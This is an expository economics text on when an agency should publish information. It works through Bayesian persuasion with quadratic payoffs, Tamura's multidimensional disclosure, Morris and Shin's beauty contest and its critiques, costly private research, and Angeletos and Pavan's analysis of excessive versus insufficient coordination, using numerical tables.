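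*Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2022) solves an equivalent problem with a single receiver. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to equal k times the truth, and should reveal everything if k is above one half and nothing if k is below it. In the additive form, firms reading one public signal behave like a single firm with an exaggerated response, so investment matches the state only if their estimate is 1 − r times the truth. This means k = 1 − r.

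An agency that is unsure of r can also use the table, but it should average the losses over the possible values of r rather than average r itself, because the loss from full disclosure rises so steeply with r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. The average, 0.45, is below the threshold, so an agency that used it would publish. But full disclosure produces a loss of 0.18 in one case and 2.25 in the other, or 1.22 on average, which is worse than silence.

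In the weighted-average form, firms invest exactly what they expect the state to be, so the variance and the covariance both equal z. The agency's payoff is z(w − c), which does not depend on r. With w = 2 and c = 1, full disclosure is therefore optimal at every r. An agency with c above w would choose silence, but it would do so even with a single firm. Complementarity alone therefore never justifies silence, because the receivers must also react to the truth more strongly than the sender wants.

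Under the general linear rule with weight s on the expected state, a sender with positive w and c should publish if the multiplier s/(1 − r) is below w/c. The price-setting firms had r = 0.6 and s = 0.75, which gives a multiplier of 1.875. For a sender who wants their prices to match the state, w/c is 2, so publishing is narrowly better, with a loss of 0.77 compared with 1 under silence. If s were 1, the same r would give a multiplier of 2.5, and the sender should stay silent.

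### Revealing one thing and hiding another

Most agencies know more than one fact. Suppose demand has two parts, θ1 at home and θ2 abroad, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Firms sell in both markets, so they respond to the sum:

best action = expected (θ1 + θ2) + r × expected average action

The agency is responsible only for the home market and wants investment to track θ1, so it tries to minimize the expected squared gap between the two.

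If r = 0, the agency should publish θ1 and withhold θ2. Firms then expect θ2 to be 0 and invest θ1, so the agency's loss is 0. If r = 0.75, the same announcement makes firms invest 4θ1, and the loss is 9, compared with 1 if the agency publishes nothing. If it publishes both parts, firms invest 4θ1 + 4θ2, which misses θ1 by 3θ1 + 4θ2, and the loss rises to 9 + 16 = 25.

The agency can do better than silence by publishing one number, m = θ1 − 0.7θ2, and nothing else.

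1. The variance of m is 1 + 0.49 = 1.49.
2. Its covariance with θ1 is 1 and with θ2 is −0.7. Firms therefore expect θ1 to be m/1.49 = 0.671m and θ2 to be −0.7m/1.49 = −0.470m.
3. They expect the sum to be 0.201m, and they invest four times that, 0.805m, which is 0.805θ1 − 0.564θ2.
4. Investment therefore misses θ1 by −0.195θ1 − 0.564θ2, at a cost of 0.038 + 0.318 = 0.356.

A high m raises firms' expectations of home demand and lowers their expectations of foreign demand. Firms care about the total, so the two effects largely cancel, leaving a small increase in expected demand. The multiplier then enlarges this increase to roughly the size the agency wanted.

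This is consistent with the result about noise. If the agency had blurred θ1 with random noise of the same size as 0.7θ2, the cost would have been 6.37. Firms learn nothing about foreign demand from random noise, so they have no reason to hold back. The term −0.7θ2 works because firms care about θ2 and respond to it in the opposite direction.

### Tamura's general result

Tamura (2012), in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, shows how to find the best announcement of this kind. The method applies when the sender's expected payoff is a constant plus the average of a quadratic function of the receivers' estimates. In the example with r = 0.75, write e1 and e2 for the firms' estimates of θ1 and θ2. The reduction in cost compared with silence is the average of

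−8e1² − 24e1e2 − 16e2²

If such a function were never negative, full disclosure would be best, and if it were never positive, silence would be best. This one can be negative, as when e1 and e2 are equal, or positive, as when e1 = 1 and e2 = −0.7.

Any quadratic function of this kind can be written as a weighted sum of squares, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. The directions are the eigenvectors of the function's matrix, and the weights are its eigenvalues. Here one direction is θ1 − 0.72θ2, with eigenvalue 0.649, and the other is 0.72θ1 + θ2, with eigenvalue −24.649. Each direction has its own revealed share between 0 and 1, and the sender's gain is the sum of the eigenvalues times these shares. Disclosure is therefore still all-or-nothing, but separately for each direction, and the sender should fully reveal those with positive eigenvalues and hide those with negative ones.

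The best announcement at r = 0.75 is thus θ1 − 0.72θ2. Its cost is 1 − 0.649 = 0.351, slightly lower than with 0.7 in place of 0.72. The following table repeats the calculation for other values of r. The cost of silence is 1 in every row.

| r | Best announcement | Its cost | Cost of publishing θ1 | Cost of publishing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | θ1 − 0.16θ2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
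| 0.5 | θ1 − 0.41θ2 | 0.17 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.75 | θ1 − 0.72θ2 | 0.35 | 9 | 25 |

Partial disclosure is better than silence at every r below 1. As r approaches 1, the best announcement approaches θ1 − θ2, from which firms learn nothing about the sum, and the loss approaches 0.5. So an agency that is above the threshold for one fact should check whether it knows a second fact that receivers also care about.

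The agency needs a good estimate of r to do this. If it publishes θ1 − 0.7θ2 believing r is 0.75 when it is actually 0.9, its loss is about 3, three times the loss from silence. Miyashita and Ui extend Tamura's result to general networks of receivers. They also warn that the best public signal depends on the receivers' whole payoff structure, which the designer may not know.

Tamura's example is an organisation with two sales agents in different markets. Each agent wants to suit the local market and also to stay close to the other agent, with weight γ on staying close. The principal has the same two concerns but puts weight δ on closeness. The principal should reveal both market conditions if δ is at most (1 + 4γ)/2, and only their average if δ is higher. If γ = 1, the threshold is 2.5. The principal can safely tell more to agents who already want to coordinate, because their actions don't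 move far apart when they learn that their markets differ. Revealing nothing is never best here, since learning the average moves both agents together in a direction the principal likes.

The shape of the distribution matters when there are several facts, although it didn't with one. If the facts are jointly normal, the sender can reveal one direction without giving anything away about the perpendicular ones. Massicot and Langbort show that, once the components have been rescaled to have equal variances and no correlation, linear announcements achieve Tamura's upper bound for every quadratic aim only if rotating the state leaves its distribution unchanged. In one of Tamura's examples, with two independent and uniformly distributed components, the upper bound is 0.1348 and the best linear announcement achieves 0.1327. The loss is small there, but a sender facing another distribution may need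 a different kind of announcement. *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures* (2019) studies quadratic aims for general distributions. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) shows that when the state is continuous and has many dimensions, the sender can always do best by projecting it onto something of lower dimension, though this may be a curved surface rather than a weighted sum.

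### Signs that the test doesn't fit

An economist who advises silence because r is high should first check that receivers follow the additive form. Analysts who publish price targets follow the weighted-average form, so the threshold doesn't apply to them even if their r is 0.75.

Another warning sign is a sender who cares about crossing a threshold or hitting one of several targets. Tamura gives the example of a sender whose payoff is −(a + 1)²(a − 1)², so the ideal action is 1 or −1. Suppose the receiver's action equals the expected state, and the state is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Silence gives an expected payoff of −1. Full disclosure gives −2, because many of the resulting actions are far from either target. Announcing only whether the state is positive or negative gives −0.13, because the actions are then about 0.8 and −0.8. This partial disclosure does better than both silence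 and full disclosure, which can't happen when the sender's payoff is quadratic.

The same problem arises when receivers have only a few possible actions, as the prosecutor's partly revealing test showed. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) studies a receiver who has private information and chooses between two actions. Under a common condition on the distribution of that private information, the best rule is to reveal the state if it is below a cutoff and conceal it otherwise. Bank depositors, who either withdraw their money or leave it, are closer to this case than to that of firms adjusting their investment.

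Receivers may also misread what the sender publishes. Massicot and Langbort let the receiver's estimate differ from the correct one by up to ε, and have the sender plan for the worst case. If silence is best when the receiver makes no mistakes, it remains best when mistakes are possible. But when full disclosure would otherwise be best, the sender may do better to announce only large departures from normal, because a small departure can be misread by as much as a large one and announcing it helps the sender less. In the squared-gap example with r = 0.25, if all firms make the same mistake, announcing the state only when it is more than ε from normal beats silence for any ε.

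Finally, the test assumes that receivers know only what the sender tells them. If firms have order books, the weight they give the forecast depends on its precision, so the sender's payoff is no longer a straight line in z. A noisy forecast can then be worse than both silence and a perfect forecast. Firms may also gather less information themselves when they expect the agency to publish. In *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022), agents choose how much private information to buy after the policymaker has set the precision of the public signal. Silence can then be best for welfare if each further unit of private precision costs more than the last. Even when receivers have no other source of information, the test compares only public announcements, and a sender who can inform some receivers and not others may do better than with silence or full disclosure to everyone.

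## Allow for what receivers already know or can find out

Firms with order books rely on a public forecast more than its accuracy justifies. If the forecast is poor enough, they end up further from actual demand than if the agency had published nothing, which matters even to an agency that only wants firms to get demand right.

### Morris and Shin's beauty contest

Morris and Shin take the name of their model from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Each receiver's payoff is

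−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − average L)

where a is the receiver's action and L is its average squared distance from everyone else's actions. The first term penalises a receiver for missing the state. The second penalises it for being further from the crowd than the average receiver is. One receiver is too small to affect the average of L, so it makes its own L small, and its best response is the weighted-average form.

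In the second term, one receiver's gain is another's loss. Suppose three quarters of analysts publish a price target of 0 and one quarter publish 4. L is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for an analyst in the majority and 0.75 × 16 = 12 for one in the minority, and the average is 6. Each majority analyst is 2 below the average and each minority analyst is 6 above it, so the gains and losses cancel because the majority is three times as large. If all the analysts moved to the same target, every L would be 0 and nobody would beat the average, so the analysts gain nothing as a group from being close together, even though each wants to be close to the others.

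Total welfare therefore depends only on how close actions are to the state. Morris and Shin divide total welfare by 1 − r, which gives the negative of the average squared gap between action and state. We call this average squared gap the loss.

Without private signals the loss is simply 1/p_y, so a more precise forecast always helps, however strongly receivers want to coordinate.

### When a noisy forecast does harm

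Now let each firm have a private signal too, and keep the flat prior for the moment. Firms put weight g = p_y/(p_y + (1 − r)p_x) on the forecast, as derived earlier, and 1 − g on their own signal. A firm's action misses θ by g times the public error plus 1 − g times its private error. The errors are independent, so

loss = g²/p_y + (1 − g)²/p_x = (p_y + (1 − r)²p_x) / (p_y + (1 − r)p_x)²

The table sets r = 0.75 and p_x = 1.

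| p_y | Weight on the forecast | Weight its accuracy justifies | Loss from public error | Loss from private errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

If firms used the weights in the third column, the loss would fall steadily, from 1 to 0.89, 0.67 and 0.5. But they put three times the justified weight on the forecast of precision 0.125, and its error adds more to their loss than they remove by relying less on their own signals.

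An agency might ask whether a slightly better forecast would help, or whether it should publish a forecast at all. These questions have different answers. Differentiating the loss with respect to p_y shows that a little more public precision does harm when

p_y/p_x < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Comparing the loss with 1/p_x, which is the loss under silence, shows that silence beats the forecast when

p_y/p_x < 2r − 1

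With r = 0.75, the first threshold is 0.125 and the second is 0.5. Suppose the agency's forecast has precision 0.3 and a new survey would raise it to 0.4. The survey would cut the loss from 1.20 to 1.09, but publishing nothing would cut it to 1. The agency should therefore stop publishing if it is allowed to. If the law requires it to publish, it should pay for the survey if the survey is cheap.

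Neither kind of harm can occur unless r is above one half. If firms give a very noisy forecast k times the weight its accuracy justifies, the benefit of using it grows in proportion to k, but the damage from its error grows with k². The net gain is proportional to 2k − k², so firms still benefit from the forecast as long as k is below 2. Here k is 1/(1 − r), which exceeds 2 only when r exceeds one half.

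If r is above one half, the loss first increases and then falls as p_y rises; otherwise it only falls. So an agency whose precision is limited should publish either its best forecast or nothing, which Morris and Shin call a "bang-bang" solution. It should not add noise to its forecast to reduce overreaction.

Better private information always reduces the loss, but it also means that a forecast must be more precise to reduce the loss further. With r = 0.75, a forecast of precision 1 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.68 when firms' own signals have precision p_x = 1. If p_x rises to 4, the same forecast increases the loss from 0.25 to 0.31.

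Morris and Shin have early official statistics in mind. Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, critics blamed flawed earnings data for overly tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998.

The same thresholds apply to firms that follow the additive form if the agency wants their investment close to what it would be with full information. The multiplier enlarges every error equally, with or without the forecast. An agency that wants investment to equal θ itself also has to allow for the multiplier.

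### How poor does the forecast have to be?

Newspapers and central bankers took Morris and Shin's result as an argument against transparency. Svensson (2006) disagreed in a comment titled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. He kept their model and asked which parameter values produce the result. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) reaches its maximum of one eighth at r = 0.75. A small improvement in the forecast can therefore do harm only if r is above one half and the forecast is less than one eighth as precise as a single firm's private signal. At other values of r, the forecast has to be even less precise. For example, it must be less than 3/32 as precise as the private signal when r is 5/8 or 7/8.

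Svensson thinks this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent does. He cites work by Christina and David Romer showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than those of the private sector. His conservative benchmark is a forecast exactly as precise as a private signal. Since 2r − 1 is always below 1, for every r publishing such a forecast is better than publishing nothing.

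He adds that a central bank can never eliminate all public information. The prior illustrates this, because it works like a public signal that is already out. With a prior of precision 1, as in most of the worked examples so far, public precision starts at 1 even when the agency says nothing. A forecast can then do harm only if each firm's private signal has a precision above 8. If r = 0.75 and p_x = 20, a forecast needs a precision of only 4 to do better than silence, compared with 10 under a flat prior.

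Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their published reply. They consider the comparison with silence more relevant for an agency deciding whether to disclose, and they point out that the precision a forecast needs to be better than silence can be high. At r = 0.9, silence is better than any forecast less than 80 percent as precise as a firm's own signal, at least under a flat prior. Whether such an agency should disclose is therefore an empirical question about the quality of its forecast.

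Their reply also allows the errors in different signals to be correlated. Two agents each have a private signal that contains a shared error, called conventional wisdom, and an individual error. The central bank has one source that contains the same shared error and a second, independent source. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or only the independent one. When r = 0.5 and the shared error enters the bank's first source at full strength, the best estimate has an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for the independent source. Yet the loss is lower if the bank publishes only the independent source (0.347) than if it publishes its best estimate (0.389).

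The example is a good warning to an agency that builds its forecast by surveying the firms that will read it, but it has little to do with coordination. At r = 0 the two losses would be 0.375 and 0.333, so the less accurate forecast is better by the same margin, because it gives firms information they didn't already have. Both forecasts also beat silence, which gives a loss of 0.5. Svensson replied that the shared error should enter the bank's source at half strength, as it would if the bank collected and averaged the private signals. The loss from publishing the best estimate is then only 0.2.

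This exchange does not refute Morris and Shin's mechanism, but their result is a weak general argument for withholding information. An agency should publish its forecasts if they are at least as good as a typical firm's own information. That is a much lower standard than matching what the whole industry would know if firms pooled their order books. Publishing is riskiest for an agency with a small forecasting staff that covers a specialised market where suppliers have detailed order information and watch each other closely.

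Whether to disclose information also depends on the policymaker's other powers. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* cites a result by James and Lawler that public information always lowers welfare when the policymaker can also influence payoffs directly. An agency that can respond to a forecast with a tax or a subsidy may not need to publish the forecast.

*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) finds that sharing information can do harm even without the zero-sum race. It studies a platform that decides how information flows between its users, who play a beauty contest in which each user's ideal action also depends on a private type. The complete network can be worse for welfare than a sparser one, even though welfare counts the full cost of failing to coordinate and the platform can't change the precision of any signal. Earlier work on organisations had found that complete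 information was best for everyone.

### When firms pay for what they know

So far, firms have had the information in their order books for free. If they have to pay for market research, a public forecast changes how much of it they buy. Morris and Shin expected this to strengthen their case, because a firm that gives little weight to its own information has little reason to pay for it.

Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, came to the opposite conclusion. In their model, the authority first sets the precision of the forecast. Each firm then buys private precision at a price of q per unit, and finally the firms see their signals and act. The amount of research that firms buy follows in three steps:

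1. A firm's private error costs it (1 − g)²/p_x, because it moves the firm away from both the state and the crowd, and the weights on those two distances add up to 1.
2. One more unit of precision therefore saves the firm (1 − g)²/p_x². The firm may also adjust its weights, but it has already chosen the best ones, so a small adjustment makes no difference.
3. Setting this saving equal to q and substituting for g gives p_x = 1/√q − p_y/(1 − r), or zero if that is negative.

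Economists call the fall in p_x crowding out. A firm that ignored the others would cut its research by one unit for each unit of public precision. With r = 0.75, each firm instead cuts four units, because it has less reason to do research when the others do less. The factor of four is 1/(1 − r), the same multiplier that applies to reactions in the additive form.

The next table uses r = 0.75 and q = 1/16, with a flat prior and a free forecast. In the original payoff, the squared gap from the state has weight 1 − r, so each firm's total cost is its research spending plus a quarter of the loss.

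| p_y | Private precision bought | Loss | A quarter of the loss | Spending on research | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A better forecast makes firms less accurate, but they save enough on research to be better off. As long as firms still buy research, each unit of public precision raises welfare by q, the price of a unit of private precision. Colombo and Femminis show that this holds for every r between 0 and 1.

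The saving is large because firms do much of their research to get ahead of each other. Without a forecast, a firm that buys a little more precision gains q, but the group gains only (1 − r)q because other firms lose the rest. Research also has a benefit that firms ignore. It makes the industry rely less on the forecast, which firms otherwise overuse. This benefit grows with the weight firms give the forecast, and it exactly offsets the waste when that weight is one half.

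Crowding out helps in the cases where Morris and Shin found harm. With private precision held fixed, a better forecast does direct harm only if firms give their own signals a weight above 1/(2r), which is always more than half. Firms that give their own signals more than half the weight also buy more research than is good for them as a group, so a better forecast helps by discouraging some of it.

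The conclusion depends on what the agency counts. An agency that values accuracy at its full weight, instead of a quarter of it, would add the loss to the spending, get 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the three rows, and prefer silence. An agency that ignores the firms' research spending would prefer silence even more strongly.

If the forecast is costly too, each unit of public precision raises welfare by the private price minus the public price, as long as firms still buy research. The public price is each firm's share of the forecast's cost, which should be low in a large industry because one forecast serves everyone. A public price somewhat above the private one can still be worth paying, but only if the forecast replaces all private research, because a more modest forecast would cost more than the research it replaced. With r = 0.75 and a flat prior, the authority does best to replace all private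 research if the public price is up to 1.56 times the private one.

*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) uses a more general model to show that firms may buy the wrong amount of information even if they use it efficiently. Szkup (2012) gives the conditions in slides discussing an earlier draft. Firms that use information efficiently buy too little of it if each is harmed by dispersion in the others' actions. More precise signals would reduce that dispersion, but a firm deciding how much research to buy ignores the benefit to others. If firms benefit from dispersion in others' actions, they buy too much. When the only inefficiency is that firms put too much weight on coordination, they buy too little private information.

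### Research that gets harder as firms do more of it

A firm probably learns more from its first few customer interviews than from the next few. *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) allows for this by letting each further unit of precision cost more than the last. It proves that a better forecast raises welfare at every r and every level of public precision if and only if costs are linear, meaning that each unit of precision costs the same.

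This is because rising marginal costs weaken crowding out. When a better forecast makes research less valuable, firms cut their most expensive units of research first. The remaining units are cheaper, so firms soon stop cutting. They save less on research than under linear costs, and the savings may no longer offset the direct harm from the forecast. If the marginal cost rises very steeply, firms hardly change their research at all, and Morris and Shin's original analysis applies.

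Let λ be the percentage by which the marginal cost of precision rises when precision rises by one percent. Linear costs have λ = 0 and quadratic costs have λ = 1. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* gives the values of r above which a better forecast can do harm. (The paper's verbal definition of welfare omits the factor 1 − r on the squared gap, but its formulas include it.)

| λ | Harm to welfare net of research costs is possible if r exceeds | Harm to accuracy alone is possible if r exceeds |
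|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (never) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second column is (λ/2 + 1)/(λ + 1) and the third is λ/(2(λ + 1)). An agency that counts research costs has the most reason to publish when those costs are linear, because firms then save the most money on the research that publication crowds out. If the agency cares only about accuracy, linear costs are the worst case, because firms then give up the most information.

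Crossing a threshold in the table makes harm possible but not certain, because the forecast must also be poor. Szkup's slides give the condition for the beauty contest. In the notation used here, a small improvement in the forecast lowers welfare net of research costs when

p_y/p_x < (2r − 1 − 2(1 − r)/λ)(1 − r)

where p_y includes the precision of the prior and p_x is the private precision that firms choose. At r = 0.9 and with quadratic costs, the right-hand side is 0.06. It would be 0.08 if private precision were fixed. So costly research narrows a range that Svensson already considered implausibly small.

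Crowding out can also be stronger than under linear costs. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) measures information by how much it reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and makes its cost proportional to that reduction. When agents don't interact, each unit of public information replaces one unit of private information, so the total stays the same. With complementarity, agents value public information more highly and give up more than one unit of private information for it, so they know less in total. But when the public forecast is very poor, a small improvement always raises welfare, because agents facing great uncertainty spend more on research than is efficient. This differs from Morris and Shin's model, in which the harmful forecasts are the very poor ones.

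*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) finds a similar conflict between information and welfare when receivers can pay to check the facts themselves. When their findings are shared more widely, receivers make fewer checks. They can end up with less information overall, yet every type of receiver is better off on average because they spend less on checking.

Cheaper research can make publication riskier. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) observe that better information technology has greatly reduced the cost of acquiring and processing information. If costs are linear and the agency publishes nothing, a firm buys 1/√q units of precision at price q, so it buys twice as much when the price falls to a quarter. The agency's forecasts may then compare badly with what firms know, even if they once compared well. The agency should keep checking its forecasts against the firms' own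 and be prepared to improve or withdraw them.

Firms also won't necessarily gather independent evidence if the agency stops publishing. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* describes earlier models in which a signal becomes more valuable to an agent as more of the other agents observe it. So firms may all subscribe to the same trade newsletter, whose errors would spread just as the agency's did, and they would have to pay for it.

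### When the agency doesn't know what research costs

An agency may know roughly how accurate its own information is but know little about what firms spend on research or how quickly that cost rises. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* also gives a rule for this situation. For each level of public precision, the policymaker finds the lowest welfare possible under any cost function whose marginal cost never falls, then chooses the precision for which this minimum is highest. The paper calls this choice robust.

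The worst cost function is always linear. If two cost functions lead firms to buy the same precision, the last unit costs the same under both. With linear costs, each earlier unit costs as much as the last one, whereas with rising marginal cost the earlier units cost less, so the total cost is lower.

In the beauty contest, the worst case occurs when research is so expensive that no firm buys any. Firms then know only the prior and what the agency tells them, and a more precise forecast always helps. Full disclosure is therefore robust at every r between 0 and 1, even though a more precise forecast can do harm under some cost functions.

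This is a good argument for publishing when the agency has no idea what firms know, but a much weaker one when it can see that firms easily get good information from their order books. Such an agency can rule out the worst case and should go back to comparing p_y with p_x.

The rule extends to other aims if the sender's payoff can be written as

ζ × dispersion + η × volatility − spending on research

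where ζ and η are the values the sender places on the two kinds of variation, after allowing for how well actions match the state. A better forecast raises volatility and lowers dispersion. Full disclosure is robust if and only if η is positive.

Take the sender from the previous section, who values the match with the state at w and dislikes variation at a rate c. If firms follow the additive form, η equals w(1 − r) − c, the same expression that determined whether to publish when firms had no other information. With w = 2 and c = 1, where the sender wants investment to equal the state, full disclosure is robust when r is below one half and silence is robust when r is above it. The earlier threshold therefore still holds when firms can do research at an unknown cost, as long as the sender counts that cost and plans for the worst case.

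A noisy forecast can be the right choice for a sender who mildly dislikes common swings and strongly dislikes disagreement between firms. The first improvements in the forecast reduce disagreement while adding little to common swings, but later ones mostly add to the swings. The right amount of noise depends on the most that firms could find out for themselves.

Following the robust rule can also lead a sender to publish when a better-informed sender would stay silent. Suppose firms compete in quantities, each firm's production cost is the square of its output, and the price falls by δ for each unit of average output. With quadratic research costs, a better forecast can reduce total profit net of research costs if δ is above 3, and silence is best if δ is high enough. The firms' output choices are strong substitutes, so they profit from acting on different information, and a common forecast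 makes them act more alike. Full disclosure is still robust at every positive δ, because η is positive. An agency should therefore learn how research costs rise, even roughly, if it can, before it relies on the worst case.

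## Ask whether receivers coordinate too much or too little

In Morris and Shin's beauty contest, receivers gain nothing as a group from acting alike, so the extra weight they give a public forecast only makes them less accurate. Other groups do better when their members act alike, but each member ignores part of that benefit when deciding how closely to follow the others. An agency that wants to maximise the receivers' total welfare therefore has to compare the group's benefit from coordination with each receiver's own incentive to coordinate.

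Angeletos and Pavan make this comparison with an imaginary planner. The planner can't pass information from one firm to another, but can tell every firm how to respond to whatever it learns, and picks the response with the highest average payoff. That response is

action = (1 − r*) × expected first-best action + r* × expected average action

The first-best action is the one the planner would choose for everyone if everyone knew the state. The desired coordination weight, r*, is the weight the planner wants firms to put on each other's actions. In their own best response, firms use the weight r instead of r*, and the full-information equilibrium action instead of the first-best one. Firms coordinate too much if r is above r* and too little if r is below it.

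### How to calculate r and r*

Let a receiver's payoff U be a quadratic function of its own action k, the average action K, the standard deviation σ of actions around that average, and the state. Write U_kk for the second derivative with respect to k, U_kK for the effect of K on the marginal payoff of k, and so on. Then

r = U_kK / (−U_kk)

r* = 1 − (U_kk + 2U_kK + U_KK) / (U_kk + U_σσ)

The numerator measures how fast the group's payoff falls when everyone moves away from the best action together, and the denominator measures how fast it falls when actions spread out around an unchanged average. So r* is one minus the ratio of the group's loss from volatility (variation of the average action around its full-information level) to its loss from dispersion.

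More weight on the public signal lowers dispersion but raises volatility, so the planner has to trade one against the other. When both are equally harmful, the planner only wants to minimize total error, so r* is 0 and firms should weight signals by their precision. When errors that all firms share are less harmful than errors that differ between firms, r* is positive.

U_KK and U_σσ affect r* but not r, because they describe effects of other people's behaviour that no single receiver can change. If both are zero, r* = 2r. A firm that invests more when others do gains from their investment, and they gain equally from its own, but the firm counts only its own gain. Complementarity by itself therefore makes coordination insufficient. With payoffs scaled so that U_kk = −1, coordination is excessive only if

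r + U_KK < (1 − r)U_σσ

For a positive r, this means that receivers must suffer from common swings in other people's actions or benefit from disagreement among others. (Angeletos and Pavan print this condition with one sign reversed; the version here follows from their definition of r*.)

*Socially Optimal Coordination* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) uses a payoff that separates the two motives. Each receiver loses the squared distance between its action and the state. Being close to the others is worth v per unit to the individual and s per unit to the group, which gives the weights r = v/(1 + v) and r* = 2s/(1 + 2s). If v and s are both 1, r is 0.5 but r* is 0.67. Receivers then coordinate too little even though they value closeness as much as the group does, because a receiver who moves closer to the others also brings them closer to itself. The two weights are equal only if s is half of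 v. In the beauty contest, s = 0.

### The same reaction in two games

If two games both have r = 0.3 and equally precise public and private signals, the formula for equilibrium weights implies that receivers in both games put 0.59 of their total weight on the public signal.

In the beauty contest, the average payoff is −(1 − r)[(K − θ)² + σ²]. Volatility and dispersion reduce it equally, so r* = 0 and the efficient weight on the public signal is 0.5.

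In the other game, firms invest, and each earns θk + rKk − k²/2. The average of k² across firms is K² + σ², so the average payoff is

θK − (0.5 − r)K² − 0.5σ²

At r = 0.3, a unit of volatility causes a loss of 0.2 and a unit of dispersion causes a loss of 0.5. Volatility causes the smaller loss because firms that all invest too much together raise each other's returns, a benefit that scattered errors lack. The two losses give r* = 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, so the efficient weight on the public signal is 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71.

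The table sets both precisions to 1, keeps the flat prior, and measures cost in units of the cost of dispersion.

| Weight on the public signal | Volatility | Dispersion | Cost in the beauty contest | Cost with investment spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.59 (what receivers choose) | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Receivers divide weight between the two signals in the same way in both games, but this reaction is excessive in the beauty contest and insufficient in the investment game. The investing firms respond 1.43 times as strongly to both signals because they follow the additive form. If the return on the state is (1 − r)θ instead of θ, as in Angeletos and Pavan's version, r* is still 0.6 but the two groups behave identically, so an economist with data only on actions and signals can't tell the games apart.

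Publishing a forecast can help even when receivers overreact to it. In the beauty contest at r = 0.3, a better forecast always reduces the loss, even though receivers rely on it too much. To tell whether publishing helps, the agency needs to know how large the inefficiency is and whether it would remain if everyone knew the state.

### Three classes of economy

Angeletos and Pavan sort economies by whether the full-information equilibrium is first-best and whether r equals r*. They also split the effect of information into accuracy, the total precision of what a receiver knows, and commonality, the correlation between different receivers' errors about the state. A more precise public signal raises both, while a more precise private signal raises accuracy and lowers commonality.

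**Efficient economies.** If the full-information equilibrium is first-best and r = r*, more information of either kind always raises welfare. A better signal can't make the planner worse off, because the planner could add noise to recover the old one. Firms already do what the planner would have them do, so a better signal can't make them worse off either.

The loss from noise in such an economy is proportional to (1 − r)/(p_y + (1 − r)p_x), where p_y again includes the precision of the prior. A unit of public precision therefore reduces this loss as much as 1/(1 − r) units of private precision. An agency can use this ratio to choose between a detailed report that every reader interprets differently and a simple one that everyone interprets the same way. At r = r* = 0.5, the simple report is as good as a detailed one with twice the precision.

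**Economies that are inefficient only under incomplete information.** Here the full-information equilibrium is still first-best, but r differs from r*. Greater accuracy at a given commonality always helps, because it reduces volatility and dispersion together. Greater commonality can do harm if receivers already coordinate too much. Hellwig (2005), in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, derives the exact limits:

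- More public precision can reduce welfare only if 1 − r* is more than twice 1 − r.
- More private precision can reduce welfare only if 1 − r* is less than half of 1 − r.

Between these limits, both kinds of information help even though firms use them inefficiently. When 1 − r* is more than twice 1 − r, publication can do harm, but only if the forecast is poor. Under a flat prior, silence beats publication if p_y/p_x is below 2r − 1 − r*, which is the beauty contest threshold minus r*. At r = 0.75, raising r* from 0 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and if r* is 0.5 or more, silence never beats publication, however poor the forecast.

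A government can also correct how much receivers coordinate instead of hiding the forecast. Angeletos and Pavan propose taxing each unit of action at a rate proportional to (r − r*)(K − θ) and returning the revenue to receivers in equal shares. If r is above r*, the tax is high when average investment K is high relative to the state θ, which makes following the crowd less profitable. Receivers then act as if their coordination weight were r*, and any improvement in the forecast helps. To set the tax, the government must be able to observe or work out the state afterwards.

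**Economies that are inefficient even under full information.** In these economies, the first-best action differs from what fully informed receivers would do. It matters whether receivers respond to the state too much or too little. A constant difference between the two actions doesn't matter, because information can't change it. Let φ be the proportion by which the first-best response exceeds the equilibrium one. In the investment game at r = 0.3, fully informed firms invest 1.43θ, while the first-best is θ/(1 − 2r) = 2.5θ, so φ = 0.75.

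Less noise always brings average investment closer to the full-information equilibrium, but this may take it further from the first-best. If r = r*, whether less noise raises welfare depends only on φ. Both kinds of information raise welfare when φ is above −1/2 and reduce it when φ is below −1/2. At φ = −1/2, the group would like a response half as large as the one it gets. The same rule applies to the lobbyist, who discloses if they want more than half of the reaction.

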